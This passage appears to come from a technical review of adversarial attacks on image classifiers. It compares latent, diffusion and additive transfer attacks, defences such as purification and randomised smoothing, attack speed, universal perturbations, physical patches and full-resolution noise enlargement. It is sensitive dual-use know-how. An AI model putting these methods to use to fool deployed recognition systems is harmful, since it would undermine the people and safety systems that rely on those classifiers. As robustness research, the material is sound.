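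Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), which Shaar and colleagues published in March 2026, transfers much better than DiffAttack. It adjusts the autoencoder's code for a photograph over 150 steps. At each step, it decodes the code into an image, makes four randomly resized and cropped copies, and averages the surrogate's loss over them. The copies help the attack still work after a classifier resizes its input. Every ten steps, LTA slightly blurs the change it has made to the code, which removes small artifacts.

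The search minimises

−(average loss on the copies) + λ · (1/n) · Σ max(|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

where n is the number of pixel values, ε is 16/255 and λ is 10. A pixel value that has moved by less than ε costs nothing, and one that has moved further costs an amount proportional to the excess. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty because clipping the pixels and encoding the result again would disturb the code.

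The penalty for exceeding the budget is weak. Halving the probability of the true class raises the cross-entropy loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. With λ = 10, that increase offsets the penalty for an average excess of 0.069, which is equivalent to exceeding the budget by nearly 18 levels in every pixel value. LTA continues to reward a higher loss after the label is wrong, so a drop in probability from 1% to 0.5% offsets the same penalty.

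These results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BFA and P2FA are pixel attacks that disrupt the surrogate's internal features. The last column gives the root-mean-square change, calculated from the average PSNR.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers | All nine | Change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 100.0% | 94.5% | 68.1% | 83.4% | about 12 |
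| BFA | 98.1% | 91.6% | 72.8% | 83.9% | about 12 |
| DiffAttack | 92.7% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.1% | about 17 |
| LTA | 100.0% | 90.9% | 86.5% | 89.9% | about 20 |

Shaar and colleagues name P2FA as the best pixel attack and report an average of 82.7% for BFA. But the nine rates they give for BFA average 83.9%, slightly higher than P2FA's average. This reduces LTA's lead over the best pixel attack from 6.5 points to 6.0. All of that lead comes from the transformers, because both pixel attacks did better than LTA on the unseen convolutional networks.

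The classifiers misclassified an average of only 10.2% of photographs passed through the autoencoder without an attack, and they would have misclassified some of these anyway. Poor reconstruction therefore explains little of LTA's success.

Shaar and colleagues didn't test OPS, the strongest attack in the February benchmark. Both papers test seven of the same unseen classifiers, and OPS has a higher success rate than LTA on all of them. On the transformer ViT, for example, OPS reached 90.6% and LTA 71.3%. Against the DiffPure defence, the rates were 88.9% and 63.9%. The papers' results for P2FA differ by less than 5 points on each of these classifiers, so their setups seem similar enough for a rough comparison. If the ranking holds in a joint test, an additive attack with a budget of 16 transfers better than a latent attack that exceeds that budget.

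### How LTA exceeds its budget

The average PSNR is enough to show that some LTA images break the budget. The root-mean-square change r can't exceed the largest change, so every image within a budget of 16 has

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r) ≥ 20 · log₁₀(255 / 16) = 24.05 decibels

LTA's images average 22.26 decibels and DiffAttack's average 23.31. Both averages are below 24.05, the minimum for an image within the budget, so at least some images from each attack exceed the budget. Every pixel attack in the comparison averages at least 25.01.

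The number of images over the limit can't be calculated from the average alone. If no image scored below 15 decibels, the share over the limit would have to be at least 20%. The share is probably much higher, because changing a single pixel value by 17 exceeds the maximum-norm limit without noticeably affecting PSNR. The autoencoder's reconstruction alone causes a typical change of 13 levels, so the errors are unlikely to stay below 16 everywhere in a photograph.

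LTA's average success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as ε varied from 4 to 32, which confirms that the penalty restricts the attack very little. In a version without the resized copies or the blurring, adding the penalty reduced the typical change only from about 26 levels to 25 and the success rate from 96.8% to 96.5%.

LTA achieved its strongest result with VGG-16 as the surrogate, averaging 98.4%, compared with 79.3% for the best pixel attack. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 relies on simple features that many networks share. But this was also where LTA changed the images most. Their average PSNR was 18.75 decibels, a typical change of about 29 levels, so LTA also had much more freedom to alter the images than its rivals did.

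Larger changes can't explain LTA's lead over DiffAttack, though. Without the resized copies, LTA had an average PSNR of 23.09 decibels, close to DiffAttack's 23.31, and still succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with DiffAttack's 51.1%. Its pictures were further from natural photographs, with an FID of 83.8 against DiffAttack's 49.0. At this PSNR, LTA also loses its lead over the pixel attacks, since P2FA succeeded 83.4% of the time while changing the pixels much less.

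A simple extra test would make the comparison with pixel attacks fairer. Clipping during the search may disturb the code, but an attacker can clip the finished image once:

x' = clip(D(z), x − ε, x + ε)

D is the decoder. Testing these clipped images on the same networks would show how much of LTA's success depends on changes larger than 16 levels.

### Do smoother changes transfer better?

Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's success to low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image. High-frequency changes vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. If a classifier halves an image's width by averaging pairs of pixels, changes of +10, −10, +10, −10 average to zero, while +10, +10, −10, −10 become +10, −10 and survive. Shaar and colleagues also argue that smooth changes affect features that different kinds of network share, whereas fine patterns exploit quirks of the surrogate.

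Across 100 photographs, the differences between LTA's adversarial images and the originals were more concentrated at low frequencies than those for any rival attack. These differences include the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, which are probably mostly lost fine detail, so the attack's own changes may be even smoother.

The measurement shows that LTA's changes are smooth, but not that smoothness makes them transfer. The February benchmark is a better test because it includes TIM, an additive attack that is little more than the momentum attack with smoothing. TIM blurs the gradient before each step, which approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image. Under DiffPure, TIM succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the momentum attack. On the four transformers, TIM averaged 18.5%, compared with 22.8% for the momentum attack. In this case, a smoother perturbation survived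 purification better but transferred less well to transformers, where LTA has its biggest advantage.

*TRAIL* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on an earlier theoretical study. A perturbation is more likely to transfer if it densely combines robust image features, which are patterns that still indicate a class after a small disturbance. Smoothness alone isn't enough, since a gradual darkening from left to right is smooth but gives little information about what the picture shows.

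The additive attack DRA fits this explanation. It first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the way real images of each class vary. In the February benchmark, its success rate averaged 86.4%, and it was the most successful untargeted attack against adversarial training (70.8%) and randomised smoothing (85.7%). An attacker can therefore learn something about natural images from the surrogate and still output x + δ.

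### What each defence assumes

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the kinds of change it was trained against, usually those within a norm budget. The network may also resist other adversarial images, but the training does not guarantee this. For example, the robust network in SCOOTER resisted AdvPP much better than it resisted DiffAttack, although neither attack has a pixel budget. Additive attacks can also get past a defence by using a larger budget than the defence covers, as PGD did against a certified defence in tests by Song and colleagues.

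Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, no change with a Euclidean norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

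That radius is tiny compared with the changes made by the attacks in the benchmark. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by d gives a Euclidean norm of about 388 · d. The radius of 0.64 therefore covers a uniform change of less than half a level per value. A uniform change of 16 levels has a norm of about 24, and LTA's typical change of 20 levels about 30. The guarantee covers neither attack, so their successes against smoothing don't contradict the proof.

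Purification relies on a different assumption, that the defender can remove the adversarial change without removing the subject of the picture. Two of the five defences in the benchmark, HGD and NRP, use trained networks to clean the image. DiffPure adds some random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model should rebuild a natural image without it.

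In the three-pixel example, purification stops an additive attack but not the decoder's. Suppose again that natural images have the form (z, 1 − z, 0.5) and that purification moves an image to the nearest natural one. An additive attack with a budget of 0.09 turns (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) into (0.51, 0.49, 0.41), which scores −0.04 and gets the wrong label. Purification restores the third pixel to 0.5, which raises the score to 0.05 and corrects the label. The decoder's adversarial image, (0.48, 0.52, 0.5), is already natural, so purification leaves it unchanged, and it keeps its score of −0.1 and its wrong label.

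Chen and colleagues use this reasoning for DiffAttack, whose images have already been through a denoising process much like the defence. Huang and Tang likewise argue that denoising reduces adversarial noise while the attack keeps working. To test their reasoning, Chen and colleagues built attacks on Inception v3, purified the images, and gave them to the same network. They report how much accuracy each defence restored. The figures below are that gain plus the accuracy without a defence, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

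| Attack | No defence | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 0.0% | 3.2% | 47.0% |
| PI-FGSM | 0.0% | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| NCF | 17.4% | 28.4% | 32.2% |
| DiffAttack | 13.9% | 16.2% | 27.8% |

The additive attack PI-FGSM left the network with lower accuracy than DiffAttack did after both defences. Chen and colleagues point out that purification restored the least accuracy against DiffAttack, but DiffAttack had lowered accuracy less to begin with. PI-FGSM also beat DiffAttack under DiffPure in the February benchmark, by 38.3% to 34.3%. PI-FGSM moves any change beyond the budget into neighbouring pixels, which makes its pattern coarser. Together with TIM's result, these results suggest that coarse changes are hard to purify whether or not a generative model produces them.

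LTA did better than DiffAttack against all five defences in the tests by Shaar and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA averaged 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for BFA, the next best. Under DiffPure, LTA reached 63.9% and DiffAttack 35.5%. Shaar and colleagues credit the smoothness of LTA's changes, but the size of those changes may matter as much, because noise that hides a change of 12 levels may not hide one of 20.

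None of these attacks included the defence in its search. An attacker who knows that the target uses DiffPure can search for images that still fool the classifier after purification, so these rates don't measure how well the defences would work against an informed attacker.

### Training on more than a norm ball

Defenders can reply that the norm ball was only ever one choice of training set. The definition in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* replaces it with the images that a generator g can produce from a photograph x. Adversarial training then solves

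minimise over the network: the average of max L(g(z, x)) over ‖z‖ ≤ ε

This is the same procedure that Mądry and colleagues used, with a bounded code z in place of the pixel perturbation. A defender could use LTA's decoder as g and train on the most damaging images it can make near each photograph. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) provides early support for going beyond norms. It trained networks against changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity, and the networks resisted several kinds of attack that the training hadn't included, including recolouring and spatial distortion.

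Training on a wider set of images again risks using wrong labels. If a generator turns a 7 into something that people read as a 2, training the network to call that image a 7 would teach it a mistake. The defender also has to choose a generator, and an attacker can switch to another. Protection against one generator may not carry over to another, just as it didn't carry over between additive and spatial attacks in the tests by Jordan and colleagues.

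The 2026 results don't show how well this approach would work against attacks like LTA, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Shaar and colleagues included a defence trained on images from a latent or diffusion attack. A useful test would be to train a network on images from one decoder and attack it through another, with people checking that the images kept their class. The test would also count mistakes on ordinary photographs, since the adversarially trained network in the February benchmark already seems to mislabel about 40% of them.

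## Speed, reuse and image size

An attacker who wants to alter a million photographs needs an attack that is fast as well as effective. Speed depends mainly on whether the attack runs its search once, during training, or again for each image. There are attacks of both kinds among those that add a perturbation and those that generate the image directly.

| | Search during training | New search for each image |
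|---|---|---|
| Adds a perturbation | AdvGAN, NODE-AdvGAN | PGD, momentum attack |
| Outputs the whole image | Generator of Naseer and colleagues, Adaptive GAN | DiffAttack, Latent Transfer Attack |

### Seconds per image

Shaar and colleagues timed eight attacks that run a new search for each image. They ran 100 photographs one at a time on a V100 graphics processor, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column gives each attack's average success rate on nine networks, including the surrogate. They print BFA's average as 82.7%, but the nine rates they list for it average 83.9%, so the table uses 83.9%.

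| Attack | Output | Seconds per image | Time for 1,000 images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | Perturbation | 0.53 | 9 minutes | 52.2% |
| ANDA | Perturbation | 1.59 | 27 minutes | 74.1% |
| MFAA | Perturbation | 1.80 | 30 minutes | 67.0% |
| BFA | Perturbation | 2.15 | 36 minutes | 83.9% |
| ILPD | Perturbation | 4.89 | 1.4 hours | 74.4% |
| P2FA | Perturbation | 22.71 | 6.3 hours | 83.4% |
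| LTA | Whole image | 38.14 | 10.6 hours | 89.9% |
| DiffAttack | Whole image | 68.42 | 19.0 hours | 51.1% |

The slowest additive attack, P2FA, takes 43 times as long as the fastest, while LTA takes only 1.7 times as long as P2FA. Slower attacks aren't always more successful, since BFA does as well as P2FA in a tenth of the time.

The two direct attacks are the slowest because they run a large generative network at every step of the search. LTA decodes its latent code 150 times, at about a quarter of a second per step. DiffAttack makes only 30 adjustments, but each involves several denoising steps and takes about 2.3 seconds. Stopping LTA sooner would save time and improve image quality but weaken transfer. When Shaar and colleagues increased the steps from 50 to 200, the success rate rose and both LPIPS and FID got worse.

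The table above has no time for a trained generator. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the one-step method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times come from a different setup, so they are left out of the table, but they show that a generator needs little computation once trained.

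Training a generator saves time only if there are enough images to attack. If training takes C seconds and the alternative attack takes s seconds per image, a generator with a negligible running time takes less total time after about C/s images. If training takes ten hours, that point comes after about 530 images compared with DiffAttack and about 68,000 compared with GI-FGSM.

The attacker may also have to train a generator more than once. Many generators can target only one class, so covering a thousand classes would take a thousand training runs. Adaptive GAN avoids this by taking the target class as an input. The attacker may also need to retrain when the classifier changes, unless the generator's images still fool the new version.

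### TAIGen

In *TAIGen* (August 2025), Roy, Jain and colleagues tried to make diffusion attacks faster without training a new network. Their attack adds noise to a photograph and has an existing diffusion model remove it. It interferes with this process only around what they call the mixing step, where the noisy image is supposed to settle into the distribution of real images.

At each of the chosen steps, TAIGen applies 20 rounds of the momentum attack to the partly denoised image, using a surrogate's gradients. It then undoes the resulting changes in selected regions. It selects these regions using the diffusion model's attention map for the red channel and Grad-CAM for the green and blue channels. Grad-CAM maps the regions that most support a given class, and TAIGen computes it for a randomly chosen wrong class.

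The "only 3-20 sampling steps" in TAIGen's abstract are the steps it attacks, three for faces and 20 for ImageNet photographs. Unless the attacker turns on early stopping, the published algorithm still runs the diffusion model through the whole schedule, which has 100 steps for ImageNet. The 20 attacked steps also require about 400 gradient calculations on the surrogate, whereas a 20-step PGD attack requires 20.

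Attacking a short interval of steps worked much better than attacking one step. On faces, attacking a single step with a budget of 8 succeeded 37.8% of the time. Attacking three steps with a budget of 4 succeeded 77.8% of the time, and five steps 99.6%.

The claimed tenfold speed-up comes from comparing TAIGen with one attack, ACA. TAIGen took 12 seconds per image, or 6.6 with early stopping, while ACA took 125.33 seconds. Roy and colleagues copied ACA's time from the ACA paper, so differences in hardware or software may account for some of the gap. Shaar and colleagues timed DiffAttack on the same type of processor as TAIGen. It took 68.42 seconds, nearly six times TAIGen's 12, although the two tests used different surrogates and batch sizes. TAIGen is therefore probably several times faster than earlier diffusion attacks, but still slower than most of the additive attacks in the table above.

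Roy and colleagues found that early stopping preserved image quality better but left the images easier for a purification defence to clean.

These are TAIGen's success rates on ImageNet with VGG-11 as the surrogate. AdaMSI-FGM is an additive attack with adaptive momentum.

| Attack | VGG-11 | ResNet-34 | MNASNet | ShuffleNet | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 59.0% |
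| AdaMSI-FGM | 100.0% | 58.2% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 70.0% |
| TAIGen | 94.8% | 70.6% | 80.8% | 95.0% | 97.8% |

The abstract gives 97.8% as the result for ShuffleNet, but in the results table that figure belongs to SqueezeNet.

TAIGen fooled SqueezeNet more often than it fooled VGG-11, the surrogate network whose gradients it used. The difference was larger with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, when TAIGen fooled SqueezeNet 96.4% of the time and ResNet-34 68.8% of the time. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are small networks and may mislabel many photographs that a diffusion model has redrawn, even without an attack. Roy and colleagues don't report how often that happens on ImageNet.

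The additive attacks were also limited to smaller changes. All the attacks had a nominal budget of 4, but TAIGen applies it to the noisy image during denoising, which doesn't limit the change to the finished picture. An image within 4 levels of the original has a PSNR of at least 36.1 decibels. On faces, the diffusion model's reconstruction scored 32.2 before any attack, and TAIGen's images scored between 28.4 and 30.8 with that budget. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures they scored about 23, although the figure in the abstract is above 30 for every dataset.

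### One perturbation for many images

An additive attacker can compute one perturbation and add it to every photograph, which avoids even the single pass a generator needs for each image. In the three-pixel classifier, for example, adding (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) lowers any image's score by 0.6, so it flips the label of every class A image that scores below 0.6. It never flips a class B image, because lowering the score of a class B image leaves it in class B.

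Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found such patterns for deep networks. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training photographs:

1. If x + v already gets a different label from x, move on to the next photograph.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv that gives x + v + Δv a different label.
3. Replace v with v + Δv, and project the result back into the budget.

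The algorithm repeats this until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the photographs. One pass may not be enough, because the projection can undo some earlier label changes.

With 10,000 training photographs and a maximum-norm limit of 10, the resulting patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on ImageNet's validation set, depending on the network. The pattern computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels given by each of the other five networks tested. Many of the altered photographs received the same few labels, much as the three-pixel perturbation pushes every image towards class B.

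Later work improved on this by training a generator to find the pattern. On VGG-16, the original algorithm reached 78.3%, and the universal perturbation of Poursaeed and colleagues reached 83.7% with the same perturbation budget. An attacker who uses the generator in *NAG* can make a new pattern whenever a defender learns to recognise the old one. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks produced nearly constant patterns, although they were not trained to do so.

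Some reusable noise can be made without a search. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) describes dividing a photograph into equal square tiles and randomly brightening or darkening each tile by a fixed amount. With a change of 0.05, a single random pattern had a fairly high success rate against several networks. The best number of tiles was the same for networks with inputs of 224 and 299 pixels, so the best tile size was proportional to the image size.

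A directly generated image contains its own subject, so an attacker can't add it to another photograph. The attacker can reuse the trained generator but has to run it again for each new picture. When any picture of the right class is enough, the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly instead.

### Patches in a physical scene

Many attackers can't edit the image that reaches the classifier because it comes straight from a camera, so they have to change something in front of the camera. *Réseaux neuronaux convolutionnels et reconnaissance d'images* (Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari, 2025) gives two known examples. Glasses made a network identify a man as a famous actress, and small black and white strips on a stop sign made another network classify it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

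An adversarial patch is a general version of those strips. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern, the image is

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The attacker can change the covered pixels by any amount but leaves most of the scene alone. *LaVAN* (2018) reports patterns that covered at most 2% of a photograph, stayed off the main object, and fooled Inception v3 with high success rates. The same pattern worked on many photographs and in different positions. The tests were digital, and in one version the pattern could take values outside the valid pixel range, which no printer could reproduce.

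A printed patch also has to work at different distances and angles, so in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues trained theirs on many scenes, changing its position, size and rotation each time. When they put the printed patch beside a banana, the classifier labeled the image a toaster.

A finished adversarial image can't be placed in a scene this way. If the attacker prints an altered photograph of a street and holds it up, the camera records a print surrounded by the real street. Ordinary additive perturbations are hardly easier to use, because the attacker would have to change the light from every point in view by a few levels. A patch works in a physical scene because it is small and opaque. Its pattern could come from either kind of attack, since a generator can output a sticker as easily as a whole photograph.

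The manufactured stop sign that Song and colleagues imagined is another exception, because a camera can photograph it like any other sign.

### Enlarging the perturbation for a full-size photograph

ImageNet classifiers usually shrink a photograph to about 224 by 224 pixels before labelling it, and most attacks work at that size. An attacker who wants to post the altered picture online needs it at full size. LTA's decoder outputs an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has less than 1% of the pixels in a 2448 by 3264 photograph.

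Attacking the full-size photograph is slow. Leprévost, Topal and Mancellari (2023), in *Creating High-Resolution Adversarial Images Against Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that their own black-box attack showed no convincing sign of success on such photographs after 40 hours. They proposed "noise blowing-up" instead. The attacker shrinks the photograph X to x, attacks x to get x', enlarges only the difference and adds it to the full-size original:

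X' = X + U(x' − x)

where U is the enlarging function. The attacker then shrinks X' and checks that the classifier still gets it wrong.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 100, 140, 100 and 140, and the classifier averages neighbouring pairs, which gives 120 and 120. The attack changes these to 125 and 115, a perturbation of +5 and −5. Repeating each value enlarges the perturbation to +5, +5, −5, −5, and adding this to the original row gives 105, 145, 95, 135. This row averages to 125 and 115, as the attack requires, and keeps the alternating texture. Enlarging the whole adversarial image instead would give 125, 125, 115, 115, which also fools the classifier but loses the texture.

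In general, the two results differ by X − U(x), the detail that shrinking removed. The 2023 paper shows that an earlier method from the same group, which enlarged the whole image, blurred fine detail in a comic-book page. Enlarging only the noise left no visible blur.

In the 2023 test, the researchers attacked VGG-16 using ten photographs. They ran ten attacks on each photograph with a targeted evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and combines candidate images. All 100 adversarial images still received the target label after enlargement, although the network's average confidence in it fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The attack took about an hour per image, and the resizing and checking added 0.15 seconds.

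*The Noise Blowing-Up Strategy Creates High Quality High Resolution Adversarial Images* (Topal, Mancellari and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 100 photographs, seven attacks and ten networks. The table gives the share of successful small images that still worked after enlargement, and the average confidence in the wrong label before enlargement.

| Attack | Targeted: survived | Confidence | Untargeted: survived | Confidence |
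|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm | 99.2% | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Repeated steps | 88.6% | 0.90 | 99.6% | 0.96 |
| One step | | | 98.5% | 0.52 |
| Evolutionary | 91.5% | 0.55 | 9.9% | 0.36 |
| SimBA | | | 30.1% | 0.35 |
| AdvGAN | 0.9% | 0.26 | 9.9% | 0.15 |

AdvGAN's perturbations almost never survived resizing, probably because the classifier gave the wrong label only low confidence, so a small change to the image could undo the error. The use of a trained generator is a less likely cause, because the untargeted evolutionary attack, which searches anew for each image, did equally badly. Topal and colleagues retried the failed cases with a slightly modified method and report success rates above 98.9%.

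The attacker also needs to know how the target shrinks its images. In a smaller test, Topal and colleagues compared Lanczos resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels. All 92 adversarial images kept the target label with Lanczos throughout, but only ten kept it when the final shrinking used nearest-neighbour. LTA's randomly resized copies guard against this.

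In *PoI+NBU*, a follow-up, Mancellari, Topal and Leprévost (2025) first pick out the pixels that matter most to classification and attack only those. This cut the number of rounds by as much as 67%, based on two photographs. The attack succeeded against MobileNet on 56 of 100 small images, and 44 of those remained adversarial after enlargement. In the two cases timed, the attack took 23 and 84 minutes, and enlarging the image took less than a second each time.

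Noise blowing-up doesn't require an additive attack, because it obtains the perturbation by subtraction. An attacker could subtract x from an image that DiffAttack produced, enlarge the difference, and add it to the full-size photograph. The difference would include the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, so these would appear in the photograph too. None of the seven attacks in the 2024 test was a diffusion attack, so how well this would work is unknown. The method can't be applied to an image generated from noise, because there is no full-size original to add the perturbation to.

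### Which costs come from the form of the output

| Cost or limit | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | Method | Trained generators of both kinds need one pass, while other attacks search each time |
| Training and retraining | Method | Both kinds of generator depend on the classifiers they trained against |
| Running a large generative model at each step | Method | Latent and diffusion searches need it, but a trained image generator doesn't |
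| Applying one stored pattern to many photographs | Output form | The attacker needs a perturbation or patch that is separate from the picture |
| Use in a physical scene | Neither | The pattern has to be small and opaque, or the attacker has to build the whole object |
| Keeping the detail of a full-size photograph | Output form | Adding enlarged noise keeps the original, while enlarging a finished image blurs it |
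| Surviving the classifier's resizing | Method | The attack needs a confident wrong label and has to suit the target's resizing method |
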